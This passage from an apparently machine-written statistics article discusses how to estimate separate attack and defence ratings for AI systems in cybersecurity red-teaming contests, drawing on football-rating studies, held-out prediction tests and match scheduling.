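Estimating each system's attack and defence strengths requires contests between different systems. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* matched alias1, a model built by the benchmark's developers, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on ten machines each. GPT-5 won four matches, tied four and lost two, while Claude Sonnet 4 won two, tied five and lost three. A single total score decides each match, with 100 or 200 points for a captured file and 13 points for each round in which a team's service stays up, so a win alone is not enough to tell whether it came from attack or defence.

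Separate scores for the two roles would not be enough to fix this. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 played only against alias1, so the graph linking attackers to the defenders they faced has two disconnected pieces, and more matches on the same schedule would not determine the balance between attack and defence. Matches between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 would join the pieces, provided that the organisers recorded each team's break-ins and successful defences separately.

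## Do two strengths per system predict better than one?

Separate attack and defence ratings are useful only if they predict results better than a single rating. A second rating removes an error if a system's attack and defence strengths differ, and adds noise if they are nearly equal. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many results each system has.

### When the second number pays

Suppose we measure each system's attack strength a relative to the average attacker and its defence strength d relative to the average defender. The system's role gap is a − d. A one-strength model uses the midpoint of a and d in both roles, so for a system with a = 0.8 and d = 0.2 it uses 0.5 for both and is wrong by 0.3 each time. If role gaps have standard deviation g across systems, the average squared error from using the midpoint is g²/4.

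Separate estimates avoid this error, but each of them uses only half of the system's results. With n attempts per role in even contests, an attack or defence strength has a variance of about 4/n, while the midpoint has a variance of 2/n. The second number therefore adds 2/n of noise, and it pays only if

g²/4 > 2/n, which means n > 8/g²

| Typical role gap, g | Attempts needed per role, even contests | Attempts needed per role, 10% success rate |
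|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 89 |
| 0.25 | 128 | 356 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 2,222 |

These are minimum figures, because the calculation treats the opponents' strengths as known. Reruns of the same task count only at their effective sample size. The gaps shrink as the two strengths become more strongly correlated. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, then g is 0.63 and the second number needs 20 attempts per role.

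Shrinkage is a compromise between using one strength and using two. The analyst can estimate the gap and multiply it by g²/(g² + 8/n), which is a half at the break-even point. There, the expected squared error in the gap is half what it would be with either one strength or two unshrunk strengths. This assumes that g is known, but a table of eight systems gives only a rough estimate of it.

### The football comparison

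Ley and colleagues compared ten models of football results, including versions of the Poisson model with one and two strengths per team. In the one-strength version, the log of a team's expected goals is a constant plus its own strength minus its opponent's, with an adjustment for playing at home. The models predicted 3,300 Premier League matches from the previous two years of results, and 4,268 competitive matches between national teams from the previous eight.

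The forecasts were scored with the rank probability score, which is half the sum of the squared errors in the probabilities of a home win and an away win. Lower scores are better. The bivariate models in the table allow the two teams' goals to be correlated.

| Model | Strengths per team | Premier League | National teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate Poisson | 1 | 0.1953 | 0.1651 |
| Independent Poisson | 1 | 0.1954 | 0.1653 |
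| Independent Poisson | 2 | 0.1961 | 0.1656 |
| Bivariate Poisson | 2 | 0.1961 | 0.1656 |
| Best model that ignores goals | 1 | 0.1985 | 0.1658 |

The one-strength versions predicted better in both data sets, and Ley and colleagues conclude that the best models are those with the fewest parameters per team. In the league, the two-strength versions worked best with longer half-lives than the one-strength versions (390 and 480 days, compared with 360 and 390), which makes sense if they need more results.

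The differences are tiny, though, and the paper gives no margins of error. If two models' win and loss probabilities typically differ by 3 percentage points, the standard error of the difference in score over 3,300 matches is about 0.0004. The league result would then be about two standard errors from zero, and the national result closer to one. The strengths were also estimated without shrinkage, so nothing reduced the noise from estimating the extra strengths in the two-strength models.

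A bigger problem for our purposes is that forecasts of wins, draws and losses hardly test the second number. The ratio of the two teams' expected goals depends only on their totals, a + d. Their role gaps affect only how many goals the two sides score between them. Suppose the home side expects 1.5 goals and the away side 1.0. The chance of a home win is then 49%, and the chance of a draw is 26%. If both teams attack better than they defend, so that both rates are 30% higher, these chances become 53% and 22%. Knowing about the higher rates would improve the forecast's expected score by only 0.0007, about the size of the differences in the table. In a red-teaming table, by contrast, each attack is a separate result, and the role gaps of both systems directly affect its chance of success.

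Király and Qian also found little benefit from giving each football team more than one number. On 2,048 Premier League matches, a model with two interacting factors per team (not attack and defence) had an average log-likelihood of −1.0058, worse than the −0.9854 of a single rating. A model trained on goal differences, which in its simplest form has one number for scoring and one for conceding, did slightly better than the single rating at −0.9828, but the improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.24). It also used information about goals, which the single-rating model did not.

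Over two seasons, a Premier League team plays 76 matches, scoring about 100 goals and conceding about 100. For counts, the break-even point is 2/g² goals per role, where g is the typical role gap, so 100 goals are enough if that gap is above 0.14. An AI system with 20 attempts per role needs a typical gap above 0.63. With so few results, it is sensible to start with one strength or a heavily shrunk gap, and separate ratings should be used only if they predict held-out results better.

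### Predicting held-out cells

The basic test works as follows:

1. Hide about a fifth of the filled cells, each with all its attempts, and check that the remaining cells still connect every attacker and defender.
2. Fit each model to the remaining cells, and use only those cells to choose the amount of shrinkage.
3. Predict the success rate in each hidden cell.
4. Score the predictions against the hidden results.
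5. Repeat with other cells until each one has had a turn.

Hiding whole cells matters because a model fitted to half of a pair's attempts can predict the other half without estimating attack or defence strength.

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) applied this kind of test to tables of results from many games. It hid 20% of each table together with the mirror entries, since A's win rate against B determines B's win rate against A. In red-teaming, B's attacks on A are separate results, so they can stay in the fit when A's attacks on B are hidden. The paper's model gives each player a strength and a consistency, which is how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. This model predicted better than Elo on average, but on two tables of pure noise, models with more parameters did worse.

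The best score for these predictions is log loss, the average of −log₂(probability given to what actually happened). Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues for it over the rank probability score that Ley and colleagues used. In simulations based on bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches, log loss was better at identifying the true forecaster from a given number of matches than either the rank probability score or squared error, most clearly when the rival forecasts were close to the truth. A model whose log loss is 0.1 bits lower gives the actual outcomes about 7% more probability on average (2^0.1 = 1.07).

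Log loss suits safety testing because it is sensitive to errors about rare events. If the true success rate is 10% and a model predicts 1%, the model loses 0.21 bits per attempt. If the true rate is 50% and it predicts 59%, it loses only 0.02 bits, although squared error penalizes both mistakes equally. But log loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then happens. A model that predicts from an attacker's raw success rate makes this error whenever an attacker with no successes gets its first, so even simple averages need a little shrinkage.

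The two-strength model should be compared with at least three simpler predictions: the average success rate of the whole table, the average of the attacker's row or the defender's column, and a one-strength model. Király and Qian reviewed 12 earlier studies of sports prediction and found that seven had no baseline and ten gave no margin of error. The margin of error for this comparison should come from resampling systems instead of attempts, because one unusual system affects a whole row and column.

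### Predicting one role from the other

A harder test hides all of a system's results in one role. For example, the analyst removes every attack on system X, fits the models to the remaining results, and predicts how often each attacker would break X. A one-strength model treats X as defending as well as it attacks. A two-strength model with no link between the roles treats X as an average defender, and one with a joint prior gives an estimate between the two.

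The one-strength model fails this test badly on the first section's invented table of X, Y and Z. When fitted to X's successful attacks but no attacks on X, it predicts that Y would break X in 4% of attempts and Z in 3%, while the actual rates are 50% and 80%. The average success rate in the remaining cells, 42.5%, is a much better prediction for both.

If the one-strength model usually beats the average in this test, attack results help predict defence results. If it also predicts about as well as a two-strength model whose data include half of the system's defence results, there is little reason to publish two strengths per system.

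### Recovering known strengths

Simulation shows whether the schedule has enough results to measure the gap between a system's attack and defence strengths. The analyst treats the fitted strengths as the truth, generates new results with the same pairs and numbers of attempts, and fits the model again. Several hundred repeats show how often the intervals contain the true values and how often the systems come out in the right order.

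Suppose each of eight systems attacks every other system three times, so each has 21 attempts as attacker and 21 as defender. Suppose also that the true gaps between the systems' attack and defence strengths have a standard deviation of 0.5. If every attempt has an even chance of success, the estimated gaps would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.63. If each system attacked every other system 20 times instead, the correlation would be about 0.90.

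The simulation should start from shrunk strengths, because noise exaggerates the unshrunk ones. In the example with three attempts per pair, the unshrunk gaps would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 instead of 0.5, and using them would make the schedule look better than it is.

Király and Qian simulated 200 leagues of 47 teams from their two-factor model to check that it worked when its assumptions were true. It predicted new simulated matches significantly better than a single rating, but it predicted real Premier League matches worse than the single rating did. Simulations like this show that a method can find a pattern if it exists, but a test on held-out real results is needed to show whether they contain it. A simulation from the fitted model also leaves out any interaction between particular attackers and defenders, unless the analyst adds some.

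### Choosing the next pair

If the attacker-defender graph is disconnected, the next evaluation should connect two of its pieces. Connecting all k pieces takes at least k − 1 new cells in the results table, and preferably more, so that no comparison between pieces depends on a single cell.

Once the graph is connected, the best choice depends on which quantity matters, such as A's lead over B in attack. For a candidate cell, a good approximation is

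reduction in variance = c² / (1/(m × p(1 − p)) + v)

Here m is the number of new attempts and p is the expected success rate. The current fit gives v, the variance of the cell's predicted logit, and c, the covariance between that logit and the quantity of interest. Suppose A has had 10 attempts and B 40, all in even contests, and the standard error of A's lead is 0.71. The table shows how ten more attempts would change that standard error, treating the current estimates as independent.

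| Next ten attempts | New standard error of A's lead |
|---|---|
| A attacks a well-tested defender, about 50% success | 0.56 |
| A attacks a barely tested defender, about 50% success | 0.64 |
| A attacks a well-tested defender, about 95% success | 0.66 |
| B attacks a well-tested defender, about 50% success | 0.69 |

The budget is best spent testing the attacker whose strength is less certain against a well-understood defender of similar strength. For ranking language models by comparing each with one reference model, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) similarly recommends avoiding the strongest and weakest models as the reference, because a poor choice can waste much of the evaluation budget.

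*Schedule, Rank, Profile* describes an automatic version for games. Each pair of models starts with a full quota of matches, which shrinks once the fit gives more than 95% confidence that one model is better. At 98% confidence, 78% of the quota remains. Across ten games, this took 147,015 matches instead of 384,200. In a replay of an earlier chess tournament in which every pair had played, the scheduler used 24% of the matches and put 1.1% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of matches was spread evenly.

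That rule would need changing for attack and defence, because it stops testing a pair once their overall order is clear, even if it is still unclear which of the two attacks better. The organisers would have to calculate confidence separately for each role. They should also compare any more elaborate schedule with random choice, which is hard to beat. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of choosing which systems and tasks to sample next, and found that ordinary Elo ratings were consistently reliable, including a version that picks both at random.

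### What a published rating should state

A reader should be able to find the following next to any attack and defence rating:

- The records that pooling requires, such as exact versions, the definition of success and the successes and attempts in each cell, along with any time limits.
- Which cells are empty, and whether the graph is connected.
- The formula, the prior or penalty, and the anchor. *Game Arena* (2026), for example, sets its lowest-rated chess model to zero.
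- Intervals for the strengths and for the differences that readers will care about, with an explanation of what was resampled to get them.
- How far the rules favour one role. He and colleagues do this by subtracting the advantage that a role has when every player moves at random.
- Log loss on held-out cells for the two-strength model, the one-strength model and plain averages.
- Which conclusions change under a looser or tighter prior.
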